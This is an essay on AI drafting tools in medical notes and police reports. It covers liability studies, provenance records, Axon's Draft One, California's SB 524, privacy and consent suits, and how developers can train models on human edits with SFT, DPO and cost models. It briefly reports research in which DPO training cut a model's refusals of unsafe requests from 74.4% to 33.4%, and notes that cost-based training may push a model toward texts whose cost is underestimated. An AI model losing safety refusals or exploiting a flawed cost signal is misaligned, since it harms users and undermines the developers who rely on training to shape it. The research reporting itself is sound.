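*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested 2,000 US adults, each of whom read one of four scenarios. An AI system recommended a standard or nonstandard drug dose, the physician accepted or rejected it, and the patient was harmed. Participants judged whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. According to Medical Xpress (2021), their answers depended on whether the treatment was standard and whether the physician had followed the AI. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can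 Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the American evidence as showing that lay jurors are more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting AI advice.

People may well not judge drafts the way they judged Tobia's physician. That physician was choosing between treatments, and a recommendation can be sensible even if it turns out badly, whereas a note that records the wrong dose is wrong from the start. If people do judge drafts in the same way, they will be lenient towards a doctor who approves a faulty draft and harsh towards one who spoils a correct one.

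Radiology experiments come closer to the problem of a missed error. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) describes work by Bernstein and colleagues in which potential jurors considered a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. They saw the radiologist as more liable if an AI system had found the abnormality, and as less liable if they received data on the AI's accuracy.

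A follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, gave 282 participants a case in which the AI correctly flagged a CT scan but the radiologist missed a brain bleed. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse and caused permanent damage. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that mock jurors sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice instead of once.

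The radiologist missed the bleed either way, so the jurors may have given credit for visible effort. Editing a draft is visible effort too, and might earn a doctor similar leniency, but it might equally persuade jurors that she must have seen the faulty line she missed. The radiology results can't settle this, partly because the AI in that case was right and the radiologist was wrong, whereas a doctor who signs a faulty draft has failed to catch the AI's error.

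These cases all ended in harm, so they also can't show how people assign credit when the work turns out well. In *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry*, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2023) argue that someone who uses a language model to produce a good text can't claim full credit for it, but can still deserve blame for a harmful text if she was careless in checking it. This is a philosophical argument about what users deserve, not a finding about how observers judge them.

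For scribes, this means a doctor earns little praise for a well-written note she merely approved, but may deserve blame for a bad one. That seems fair, since credit depends on the skill and effort she put in, while blame depends on what she could have done but neglected. It stops being fair if her employer takes the gains from faster notes and leaves her with the blame for errors she had no time to find. Rotenstein and colleagues estimate those gains at about $167 a month in extra visit revenue per clinician, before the cost of the scribe. That would not pay for many hours of a doctor's reading.

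## What record of an edit should be kept, and who may use it?

Liability and blame can depend on how an error got into a text, which the signed version alone doesn't show. To find out, an investigator needs a provenance record, an account of which words came from the model, which came from a person, and when. Developers who want to train a model on edits need much the same record, so anyone who keeps it for investigations also has to decide whether developers may use it.

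### What each part of the record shows

For a medical note, the fullest record starts with a recording or transcript of the visit, which shows what the doctor and patient said. Atiku and Olakotan quote a clinician whose scribe wrote that the clinician had given a percentage chance of a cure. The clinician checked the recording or transcript and found that the figure was the patient's own speculation. The draft and the signed note alone could not have shown who gave the figure.

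It helps to store the model's version with the AI draft, because vendors keep changing their software. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026), an analysis of 74 official documents, cites tests in south-west England which found that suppliers' accuracy was "not consistent over time". A hospital that investigates a March note in November may therefore be unable to reproduce the draft by running the recording through the software again.

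A change log records who altered each passage, when, and whether they typed the change or told the software to make it. The final text shows what the signer approved and later readers relied on.

If nobody keeps the draft, it is hard to work out afterwards who wrote what. In *The detectability paradox*, clinical experts correctly distinguished AI-written medical reports from human ones only 60% of the time. An automated classifier was right 98% of the time, but it classified whole reports. An edited note mixes AI and human writing, so an investigator couldn't tell from a single label who wrote a particular line, such as the one about the dose.

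Even a full log usually leaves out the reason for a change. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, lists the reason among the things a record of corrections should preserve. Software could prompt the doctor each time to say whether she was correcting the scribe or had changed her mind, but answering would take much of the time the scribe saves.

### One sentence under three rules

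Suppose the note in Yazdany's tacrolimus case reached the record with the error still in it. The scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus", and the doctor changed it to "Stop tacrolimus". She then told the scribe to shorten the note. The shorter version contained the original line again, and she signed it without rereading. An investigator's conclusion would depend on what the hospital had kept.

| What the hospital kept | What the investigator finds | Likely conclusion |
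|---|---|---|
| Only the final text | "Continue tacrolimus" above the doctor's signature | The scribe or the doctor made the error |
| The first draft and the final text | The same line in both | The scribe made the error and the doctor overlooked it |
| A full log | "Continue", then the doctor's "Stop", then the command to shorten, then "Continue" | The doctor caught the error, the scribe restored it, and she missed it the second time |

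Keeping the draft as well as the final text is a large improvement because it shows that the error began with the scribe. But here it also makes the doctor look more careless than she was, and it hides a software fault that the vendor would need to fix. A developer who had only those two versions would count the line as one the doctor had approved unchanged.

None of these rules preserves what was said in the room. If the doctor later said she had told the patient to stop the drug, and the patient remembered otherwise, only a recording could settle it.

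### Draft One

Police reports provide the clearest legal test of these choices. Draft One, from the body-camera maker Axon, drafts a report from the audio of an officer's camera. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the officer selects the footage, enters the type of incident and the seriousness of the charge, and can add details by speaking or typing. The draft has bracketed gaps for details missing from the audio. After editing the draft, the officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report and would testify to its accuracy.

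In July 2025, the digital-rights group EFF reported that Axon's Draft One did not keep the AI's original draft. Officers copied the edited text into their department's records system, and the original disappeared when they closed the window. An Axon product manager had told a roundtable that this was by design, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches". Another Axon executive argued that an officer who writes in a word processor doesn't have to save every draft either.

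EFF replied that a word-processor draft has one author, but a Draft One report has two, Axon's software and the officer. If the report contains a falsehood, the officer can blame the software, and nobody can check whether that's true. EFF's argument is stronger. A lawyer can question an officer in court about what she wrote and why, but can't cross-examine the model, so the draft may be the only evidence of what the model wrote.

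The logs Axon kept recorded little more than that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement. Some departments could not find the reports written from these drafts, and police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they had no way to list them. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office required a disclosure in each such report, and by searching for the product's name it found more than 3,000 from about four months.

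### California's SB 524

California's Senate Bill 524 became law on 10 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025), and Police1 gives its effective date as 1 January 2026. The bill added *Penal Code section 13663*, which was still in force when the publisher of the online text checked it on 24 August 2026.

Under the section, any police report written wholly or partly with AI must name each program used and state prominently that AI helped write it. The officer must sign the report to verify that they reviewed its contents and that the facts are true. For as long as the agency keeps the report, it must also keep the first draft, defined as the version produced "solely by artificial intelligence", and an audit trail identifying who used the AI and any footage the AI worked from.

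This amounts to the second rule in the table, plus the source. If a report says that a suspect made a threatening gesture, comparing it with the draft will show whether the AI wrote the phrase or someone added it later. The comparison won't show when the change was made or whether a supervisor made it, because the law doesn't require agencies to log individual edits.

The section also provides that a draft is not an officer's statement. A defence lawyer who finds a difference between the draft and the report will struggle to argue that the officer contradicted herself. That is fair, since she didn't write the draft, and it removes part of Axon's stated reason for not keeping drafts. But the section sets no penalty for an agency that loses a draft, and keeping a draft doesn't make it public. EFF notes that California exempts police narrative reports from public disclosure.

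Axon has since added a setting that keeps original drafts, which it says supports the new legislation. The setting is off by default, so a California agency has to turn it on. Another setting deletes each draft when the agency deletes the footage it was based on. Axon warns agencies not to use this second setting if they keep reports longer than footage. A California agency that ignored the warning would destroy drafts the law requires it to keep.

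Axon doesn't store the details that officers add before the software writes a draft. Its log shows only that the officer supplied some. If the draft mentions a knife that nobody mentions in the footage, the AI may have invented it or the officer may have typed it in, and the retained draft would look like the AI's work either way. To tell which happened, an agency would have to keep the officer's additions too.

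### What hospitals keep

IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a post on a prostate cancer support group's blog, summarizes a New England Journal of Medicine article by Katherine Goodman and Daniel Morgan. Goodman and Morgan believe that most US hospitals, and perhaps all, delete the transcript once the doctor finalizes the note. They base this on conversations with colleagues and in professional networks, because hospitals haven't published their policies. The main motive is fear of malpractice claims, which patients would normally file after the transcript has been deleted.

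Scribe vendors may keep recordings and transcripts with identifying details removed, and use them to develop products. A vendor can then have more evidence of how its scribe performs than the hospital that has to answer for the notes.

In a hypothetical example from Goodman and Morgan, a patient describes back pain that feels like fire across the side, hurts to touch and doesn't get worse with movement. The scribe records musculoskeletal back pain, with a plan for physical therapy. The patient's description might have suggested shingles without a rash, but a hospital that kept only the draft and the signed note would lose that description, and a reader would see nothing wrong with either.

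Technical limits are not the main obstacle to keeping more of the record. For *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, researchers at St Vincent's Hospital Melbourne collected the transcript, the uncorrected draft and the final note for each visit over 28 days in 2025.

Patients may have trouble getting the recording even when a clinic has one. Henry's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* describes *Raphael v. Mantei*, an early case in Washington state. Gail Raphael asked for the recording of a telehealth visit that ended with her doctor withdrawing from her care. State law gives patients access to their health information, except material that is solely for administrative or certain other purposes. On 7 August 2026, a trial judge ruled that the exception covered the recording because the clinic used it to help doctors prepare the written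 record.

The American Medical Association, which supported the clinic, compared such recordings to dictation and handwritten notes, and argued that all three should be protected from discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains evidence from the other. The comparison with handwritten notes is weak because a recording also captures what the doctor left out of her notes, which is what a patient who disputes them needs. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a patient's right to request her records, so a court could still order a clinic to produce a recording in a malpractice case.

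Official guidance on scribes focuses more on whether a doctor has reviewed the draft than on what she changed. According to Atiku, Ontario's privacy commissioner wants scribes to flag unreviewed text and block its disclosure until someone has reviewed it. Manitoba's health authority wants a label naming the system that generated the note. These measures help the next reader but don't preserve the words the doctor replaced.

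### Linking a sentence to its source

A record is also more useful if the doctor can consult it before she signs. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) tests a way to do this with AI summaries of patients' past records. When a clinician clicks a sentence in the summary, the original note opens beside it with the supporting sentence highlighted.

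To find that sentence, the software converts every sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures how similar the lists are. It selects the closest match in the note and marks the summary sentence "verified" if the similarity is at least 0.70. The team chose that threshold through clinical review and did not validate it statistically.

The 46 participants, from medical students to senior doctors, gave the interface an average usability score of 86 out of 100. They liked being able to check a surprising statement without searching through a long document. But they used two invented patient charts, and the study didn't measure whether they caught more errors.

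Similarity also doesn't always mean support. "Continue tacrolimus" and "stop tacrolimus" concern the same drug and differ by one word, so the software might well match them and mark the wrong one as verified. A doctor would see the contradiction if she clicked, but the label gives her a reason not to. The method can't reveal omissions either.

### The case against keeping everything

The most serious objection is privacy. People tell their doctors things they would tell nobody else, and a recording preserves them, along with anything they say about their relatives. If a patient asks the doctor to take a remark about her marriage out of the note and the doctor does so, the remark also remains in the stored draft.

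Keeping more records also creates more potential evidence for lawsuits. The law firm Goodwin's *AI Transcription Tools Under Scrutiny* (2026) warns that transcripts turn conversations into durable, searchable records, which may increase both the number of documents subject to discovery and the cost of reviewing them. Foley & Lardner, another law firm, notes in *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* (2026) that a single visit can produce audio, a transcript, a summary, a draft and system logs, each with its own risks. This is a real cost for hospitals, but fear of being found out is a poor reason to delete records, because a transcript that could help a patient prove an error could also clear a doctor who did nothing wrong.

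Staff have reason to worry too. A timestamped log shows how long each doctor spent on a note. This is useful evidence after an accident, but an employer could also use it to rank doctors by speed or discipline those who sign quickly. If that happened, doctors would soon learn to leave notes open while they did something else.

Once an employer sets a target for editing, the amount of editing stops being good evidence of review. Draft One has an optional setting that requires officers to change at least 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the words before they can submit a report. Officers must then alter even an accurate draft, and because moving words counts as a change, an officer in a hurry can swap two paragraphs. In the Davis pilot, where the median change was 9.0%, at least half of the measured notes would have fallen below the 10% minimum, including some that needed no correction. Training a model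 on edits made to meet such a quota would teach it to imitate pointless changes.

Draft One's other optional check is less harmful. It inserts absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer removes them. This should stop an officer who hasn't looked at the text at all, but one who skims it can remove the absurd sentences and still miss a wrong address.

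Goodman and Morgan propose several compromises. Hospitals could permanently remove identifying details from transcripts, use some transcripts only for quality improvement, which may protect them from discovery, or wait for new laws that shield them from malpractice suits. Anonymous transcripts would let researchers measure how often scribes make mistakes, but nobody could use them to investigate a particular patient's note.

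A hospital could instead keep different records for different periods. The draft and the log add relatively little private information to a note the hospital must keep anyway, so it could keep them as long as the note, with a way to erase sensitive remarks. The recording is more intrusive, so the hospital could delete it once patients have had a few months to read their notes and dispute them. To protect staff, it could open the log only to investigate a specific error or complaint.

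### Who may reuse an edited note

In the United States, the health-privacy law HIPAA governs what a scribe vendor may do with patients' information. The vendor works for the hospital under a contract called a business associate agreement, and may use identifiable information only as the agreement and the law allow. It would generally need each patient's written authorization to train its own commercial model on identifiable notes. Foley & Lardner's *HIPAA Compliance Risks with AI Scribes in Health Care* lists training without proper authorization first among common pitfalls.

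Vendors can avoid this requirement by de-identifying the data, if their agreement with the hospital permits it. They can remove 18 types of identifier, including names, most dates and voice prints, provided they don't know of any way to identify the patient from what remains. Or they can have an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. HIPAA then no longer applies to the data. Text is easier to de-identify than audio, because a voice is an identifier. But a note about a rare disease in someone with an unusual job may still identify the patient.

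How vendors may use patients' data therefore depends heavily on the contract. Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* reports that some contracts let vendors anonymize the data and train on it. Goodwin adds that vendors may keep recordings and transcripts indefinitely or share them with third parties, depending on the licence terms. Foley & Lardner advise hospitals' lawyers to make sure the agreement specifies who owns and controls what the AI produces.

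Some vendors treat edits as separate from patient data. Lin's *Best Practice for AI Training*, a help page for the scribe company Empathia, tells clinicians that the company doesn't train its model on patient data, but uses their style, edits and feedback to train each clinician's own assistant. An edit that shows a preference for bullet points can be separated from patient data, but a change from "Continue tacrolimus" to "Stop tacrolimus" contains a fact about a patient as well as a habit of the doctor's. Using the edits to train only that doctor's assistant is still less risky than using them to train a model that every customer uses.

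### Patients' consent

Patients can't agree to the reuse of a recording they don't know exists. In November 2025, Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego hospital group, alleging that one of its clinics had recorded his July appointment with the AI scribe Abridge without his consent. He learned of the recording by reading his notes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. De Marco (2025), in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, also reports an allegation that Sharp falsely documented patients' consent. If so, a provenance record could show whether a person typed the consent statement or the software supplied it.

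The proposed class action cites a state law that allows damages of $5,000 per violation. ArcaMax reports that Sharp declined to comment on the suit. *The Sharp HealthCare Complaint*, a page from the AI company Glacis, adds that the clinic allegedly told Saucedo the audio would stay on the vendor's servers for about 30 days and that nobody could remove it sooner. TechTarget reports that patients brought a similar suit against two other Californian health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, in April 2026.

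Gerke and Simon (2025), in the AMA Journal of Ethics, discuss a patient who signed the usual consent forms before a visit but did not consent to a new AI listening tool. That case is about recording, but the argument extends to training. Someone who agrees to the tool because it helps the doctor write the note hasn't agreed to let the vendor keep the conversation and build products with it.

Atiku found that official guidance on consent varies widely. Saskatchewan's privacy commissioner expects express written consent before a clinician uses a scribe, while the Australian commission accepts waiting-room posters as a way to tell patients about it. Patients can learn from a poster that a scribe is in use, but they aren't asked to decide what happens to the data.

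### Translators' claims

Translators have long faced a similar question because their work goes into translation memories, databases that store each source sentence with its translation so that later translators can reuse it. Copyright law generally protects a translation as a work in its own right, and a freelancer who translates from scratch usually owns that copyright until she signs it away, as most agencies' contracts require.

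A post-editor has a weaker claim. Copyright covers only her own creative contribution, which might include a heavily rewritten paragraph but is unlikely to include a replaced word or a corrected comma. In the EU, a separate right protects whoever made a substantial investment in assembling a database. For a translation memory, that is usually the agency or its client. The client may also object to reuse if the sentences come from its confidential documents.

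Translators have a stronger claim in fairness than in law. They may have set their fee for a finished text without knowing that their corrections would help build a system that lowers the price of their next job. An agency can answer that its fee covered all rights to the work. That answer is more convincing if the contract mentioned training and the translator could negotiate the price. Since a single correction is worth almost nothing, any payment would probably have to cover a translator's edits in bulk.

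### Keeping a record and training on it

Permission to keep a log for investigations doesn't include permission to train a model on it. One reason is that EU data protection law generally bars an organisation from reusing personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. In the United States, the law firm McDermott's guide *All about AI scribes FAQs for health systems and providers* lists model training among the non-treatment reasons for keeping recordings. It advises hospitals to weigh such reasons against storage and liability concerns, and the possibility that the recordings count as records patients may see.

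A hospital can justify keeping sensitive records for investigations by promising that few people will see them and that it will delete them on a fixed date. It can't make the same promises about a model trained on those records, because deleting them doesn't remove what the model has learned, and the model may serve thousands of other customers. Manitoba's guidance lets patients withdraw or modify their consent over time. A hospital can comply by erasing a recording, but a vendor that has already trained a model on it would find it much harder to do so.

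Reuse could weaken a hospital's legal grounds for keeping recordings private. The clinic in *Raphael* won because its recording served only administrative purposes. If a clinic let its vendor train a commercial model on such recordings, a patient could argue that they no longer served only those purposes.

California's SB 524 leaves unclear whether a vendor may train its models on police report data. The law bars a vendor from sharing, selling or otherwise using the information an agency gives it to process, except for the agency's purposes or under a court order. But it also allows the vendor to access processed data for "accuracy improvement, or system refinement". Axon could read this as permission to train on the data, while an agency could reply that looking at data to find a fault is different from training on it. The officers' corrections may fall outside the ban, because officers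 make them after the AI has processed the footage.

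## How can an edit be turned into a training signal?

A developer who has the model's original drafts and permission to train on the edited versions can use each edit to train the model to reproduce the final text, to prefer the final text to the draft, or to write drafts that people edit less. Misra and colleagues analyse all three methods in one framework and argue that the best choice depends partly on how thoroughly people edit.

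In their notation, x is the context, y is the draft and y′ is the final text. π(y | x) is the probability that a model produces the text y in the context x. The starting model, which wrote the drafts, is π_ref.

### The final text as a target

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model to maximize

(1 ÷ n) × Σ log π(y′ᵢ | xᵢ)

where n is the number of edit pairs, the sum runs over all of them, and log is the natural logarithm. A language model writes roughly one word at a time, so the log-probability of a whole note is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, each given the words before it.

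The draft doesn't appear in this formula. If a doctor changes "Continue tacrolimus" to "Stop tacrolimus", the developer trains the model on the corrected note as though she had written all of it. Her change may still have a large effect, because training adjusts the model most where a word was improbable, and most of the words she kept were already probable. But the formula doesn't mark "Continue" as a mistake, so that word becomes less likely only because "Stop" becomes more likely.

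SFT therefore works best if the final text is close to the best text for that context. If the doctor corrects the drug but leaves a rambling paragraph because a patient is waiting, SFT also trains the model to produce that paragraph.

### The edit as a preference

Direct preference optimization (DPO) assumes less about the editor. The final text has to be better than the draft, but it can still be far from ideal.

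The method starts from the same idea as RLHF, in which each text has a score, r(x, y). Developers usually assume that the chance of someone preferring one text to another depends on the difference between their scores:

P(y′ preferred to y) = σ(r(x, y′) − r(x, y)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. In RLHF, developers then look for a model that earns high scores without moving too far from the starting model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the solution:

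π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x)

The best model, π*, multiplies the starting model's probability for each text by a factor that grows with the score. A larger β keeps π* closer to the starting model, and dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, uses this link between models and scores in the other direction. If the scores determine the best model, we can also work out the scores from the model:

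r(x, y) = β × log(π*(y | x) ÷ π_ref(y | x)) + β × log Z(x)

Z(x) is the same for the draft and the final text, so it disappears when we subtract one score from the other. The developer can then train the language model directly, without a reward model or reinforcement learning, by minimizing the average of

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y′ | x) ÷ π_ref(y′ | x)) − log(π(y | x) ÷ π_ref(y | x))])

Each of the two inner logarithms measures how much more or less likely a text has become since training began. For example, suppose β is 0.1 and compare two possible results of training on the same edit:

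| | Log-ratio of the final text | Log-ratio of the draft | Margin (β × difference) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Model A | +2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Model B | −1 | −4 | 0.3 | 0.55 |

In model A, the final text is about 7.4 times as likely as before and the draft about 0.37 times as likely. In model B, the final text is about 0.37 times as likely as before and the draft about 0.018 times. The loss is the same for both models because it depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. The loss can therefore fall while the model becomes less likely to write the corrected note.

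If both texts become less likely, other texts must become more likely, and the loss doesn't control which ones. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that training can keep improving the objective by pushing the rejected text's probability towards zero, whatever happens to the preferred text.

Berger and colleagues describe a related limit. Preference training reorders texts within the model's range of possible outputs, so if the draft and the final text were both improbable, both may remain so. Their remedy is to use SFT first, which makes post-edits more probable, and then preference training, which teaches the model to avoid the machine's version. (This order gave their best results with real post-edits.)

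They also prefer a variant of DPO that trains toward a fixed difference between the two log-ratios, 1 ÷ (2β), instead of always rewarding a larger one. With β at 0.1, the target is 5. This suits post-edits because the final text always counts as the better one, so ordinary DPO would keep pushing the log-ratios apart indefinitely.

### How an edit pair differs from an ordinary preference pair

In ordinary RLHF, the model typically writes both of the texts being compared. A reviewer who edits a draft writes part of the final text herself, so she can add something the model would rarely have written. If a scribe wrote two versions of the tacrolimus note and both said "Continue", an annotator could choose the more readable one but couldn't teach the model to write "Stop".

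An edit also shows what was wrong more precisely than a choice between two notes does. Two notes that a model writes separately may differ in almost every sentence, and the annotator's choice doesn't show which differences mattered. A draft and its edited version usually share most of their words. Every word before the first change follows the same text in both versions, so its probability is the same and cancels out of the DPO loss. Later words follow slightly different text and don't cancel completely. DPO therefore trains on the change and what comes after it, whereas SFT also trains on everything before it. If the reviewer changed nothing, all the probabilities cancel and the loss stays at 0.69 whatever the model does.

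This similarity may also make DPO less reliable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied cases like model B, in which the preferred text becomes less likely during training. They trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often sharply raised the probability of "Yes". In one model, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01.

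They found the same problem when they trained models to refuse unsafe requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 74.4% of the requests before training and 33.4% afterwards. For more than 70% of the prompts, the preferred and rejected answers were both refusals, so the training mostly taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. Lowering the probability of one refusal apparently lowered the probability of refusals in general.

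A corrected note and its draft are often at least as similar as two refusals. But Razin and colleagues found that edit distance did not predict the problem. The similarity of the model's internal representations of the two texts, the numbers it computes as it processes them, was a better predictor. They tested this on ordinary preference datasets, where few pairs are likely to differ by a single word, so the result doesn't show that edit pairs are safe. A developer could check for the problem by tracking the probability of the final texts during training, as well as the loss.

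Filtering the data is a less obvious solution for edits than for ordinary pairs. Razin and colleagues restored the refusals by keeping only the least similar 5% of pairs, which worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. But with medical notes, such a filter might remove one-word corrections, such as "Continue" to "Stop", and keep the notes that doctors had rewritten for style.

### The amount of editing as a cost

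The developer can also ignore what the reviewer wrote and use only how much she changed. Misra and colleagues define the cost of a draft, c, as the edit distance between y and y′. The developer trains a cost model, f, to predict it by minimizing

(1 ÷ n) × Σ (f(xᵢ, yᵢ) − cᵢ)²

and then uses reinforcement learning to find a language model that minimizes the average of

f(x, y) + β × log(π(y | x) ÷ π_ref(y | x))

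over the texts that the new model writes. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model.

The cost model can estimate a cost for any new draft, including ones that no reviewer has seen. It also learns from unedited drafts, which have a cost of zero and which DPO cannot use.

The method assumes that heavier editing means a worse draft. Training would therefore treat a note that needs 80 harmless formatting changes as 80 times worse than a note of the same length that needs only "Continue" changed to "Stop". An editor who habitually rewrites would also make almost any draft look bad.

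A cost model can also predict too low a cost for unfamiliar texts, and reinforcement learning may then lead the language model to produce those texts. Misra and colleagues guard against this in their analysis by using the highest cost predicted by any cost model that fits the recorded edits reasonably well. Computing this is generally impractical, and they did not test reinforcement learning.

### What the theory assumes about editors

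To compare the methods mathematically, Misra and colleagues need a model of how people edit. They write q(y′ | x, y) for the probability that a user who receives the draft y turns it into y′, and assume that

q(y′ | x, y) ÷ q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) ÷ π*(y | x)

The balance equation is an assumption about how users edit. If the ideal model, π*, would write one version of a note nine times as often as another, users must be nine times as likely to change the worse version into the better one as to do the reverse. Users may leave many bad drafts alone, and may sometimes make a draft worse, as long as the proportions are right. The assumption also justifies using DPO on edits, although most DPO theory covers pairs that a model wrote independently.

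The assumption can fail if people are better at some corrections than others. Suppose the ideal model would include a certain safety warning nine times as often as it left it out. Reviewers find omissions hard to notice, and many like to shorten drafts. If they add the warning to 20% of the notes that lack it and delete it from 10% of the notes that have it, the ratio of those rates is two to one instead of nine to one. A model trained on those edits would undervalue the warning.

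In this framework, the "ideal" model is the one whose drafts people edit least, after allowing for the penalty on moving away from the starting model. A false statement that nobody corrects therefore doesn't count against it.

Misra and colleagues also assume that users turn any given draft into the best possible text with probability at least γ. They then prove that editing closes at least a fraction γ of the gap between the starting model and the ideal one. The gap ranges from 0, where the two models produce every text with the same probability, to 1, where they never produce the same text.

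Suppose the gap is 0.6. The gap between the final texts and the ideal model is then at most 0.06 if γ is 0.9, but could be as large as 0.54 if γ is 0.1. SFT teaches the model to imitate the final texts, so the model can end up with whatever gap remains, and more edits of the same drafts won't remove it. The developer could instead retrain the model, let users edit its new drafts, and repeat. If γ is 0.5 and each round has plenty of data, the gap would fall from 0.6 to 0.3 and then to 0.15.

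The result for DPO doesn't depend on γ, because a partial correction still shows which text is better, but DPO needs edits varied enough to distinguish good models from bad ones. Learning from cost works best when the cost is easy to predict and the starting model already writes good texts reasonably often. SFT is a good choice when editors fix nearly everything, and DPO works better when they fix only part of it.

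### Tests with simulated editors

Misra and colleagues tested this prediction on two tasks, summarizing documents and writing emails from notes. Language models simulated the users who edited the drafts. For each type of document, the researchers gave the simulated user a list of preferences, such as "structured, straight to the points, respectful, professional greeting and closing". The model that wrote the drafts, Llama 3.1 8B, could learn the list only from the edits.

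They created a strong user, who edited the draft to satisfy every preference on the list, and a weak user, who edited it to satisfy only a random selection of them. Each user produced 20,000 edit pairs for summaries and 10,000 for emails. They trained models on each set and tested them on 200 new documents, with the strong user doing all the editing. The table gives the average number of edits divided by the number of words in the draft, so lower is better.

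| Method | Summaries, trained on strong user | Summaries, trained on weak user | Emails, trained on strong user | Emails, trained on weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SFT and DPO losses combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

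As the theory predicts, SFT depended heavily on thorough editing. It nearly halved the editing of summaries when trained on the strong user's edits, but barely reduced it when trained on the weak user's. DPO did better than SFT with the weak user on both tasks, although the gap on summaries is uncertain because the SFT figure varied widely across the three runs.

The theory doesn't explain why DPO did so badly on summaries with the strong user. The summaries needed more editing after DPO than with no training, even though DPO had the better set of edits to learn from. Misra and colleagues report that models trained with DPO, alone or in combination, tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, so the researchers cut off the repetitions before measuring. One possible cause is the weakness in model B, where probability moves away from both the draft and the final text, but the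 experiments didn't test this.

Combining the two losses worked very well for summaries, but for emails with the weak user it did no better than no training, and DPO alone did much better. The method in the last row of the table tried the models trained by the other methods and increasingly used the one whose drafts the user edited least. It was not the best method in any column, but it avoided the worst failures. Most of the pattern held when the researchers used a different language model as the test user.

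A hospital or a translation agency can't use these results to decide which method to choose. The simulated users knew exactly what they wanted, never got tired, and didn't have to check a dose against their memory of a conversation. The weak user skipped preferences at random, whereas a hurried doctor is more likely to miss particular kinds of error, such as omissions. The preferences mostly concerned style and format, so the experiments don't show how well the methods teach a model to avoid factual errors. Misra and colleagues leave a study with human editors to future work.

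### Coactive learning

Learning from imperfect corrections predates modern language models. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) proposed a system that presents a result, observes how the user improves it, and updates itself. One of its examples was a person correcting a machine-translated wiki page.

They measured the quality of a correction by how much of the possible improvement it achieves. If U is the value of a text to the user and y* is the best possible text, they require

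U(y′) − U(y) ≥ α × (U(y*) − U(y)) − ξ

Suppose a draft is worth 60 to the user and the best possible text is worth 100. If α is 0.25, her edit has to raise the draft's value to at least 70. The extra term, ξ, is zero if the edit reaches 70. If it falls short, for example because she made the text worse, ξ measures by how much.

Their basic algorithm gives each text a score by adding up weighted features. After each correction, it adds the features of the final text to the weights and subtracts those of the draft. If the user adds a safety warning and deletes a greeting, warnings gain weight and greetings lose it. Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that after T rounds, the average shortfall from the best possible results is at most

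(average ξ) ÷ α + constant ÷ (α × √T)

Quadrupling the number of corrections halves the second term. Users who make only small improvements slow the learning but don't prevent it. The first term, however, doesn't shrink if users keep making bad edits. Bad edits may become more common as drafts improve, because a reviewer then has less to add and is more likely to change something that was already right. With g-AMIE, for example, edits lowered the quality of the diagnosis more often than they raised it.

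Shivaswamy and Joachims tested the algorithm on web search and film recommendations, not on translation, and the proof assumes that value is a weighted sum of features. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, extended the idea to language models by using DPO to learn from each correction. In their experiments, a stronger "expert" model stood in for the user. Rewriting only the last five tokens (words or parts of words) of a summary was enough for the system to learn. It also kept improving when, late in training, more than 35% of the "improved" summaries were worse than the drafts.

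They also compared training on these corrections with training on the usual RLHF choices between two of the model's own answers. GPT-4 rated summaries from the model trained on corrections above the untrained model's in 67% of cases, compared with 56% for the model trained on choices. For a helpful-assistant task, the figures were 59% and 54%.

The corrections in that comparison were complete new answers from the expert model, chosen to be slightly better than the draft, and they didn't have to share any of its wording. The result therefore supports learning from a better text from another source, but it doesn't show that small edits teach a model more than ordinary choices do.

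### Writing the preference down

Developers can also learn from edits without retraining the model. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) presents CIPHER, a system that describes a user's preferences in words. When the user makes more than trivial changes, a language model compares the draft with the final text and writes a short description of the preference, such as "bullet-point formatting". CIPHER stores this with a numerical representation of the context. For the next task, it finds the most similar past contexts, merges their descriptions, and adds the result to the model's instructions.

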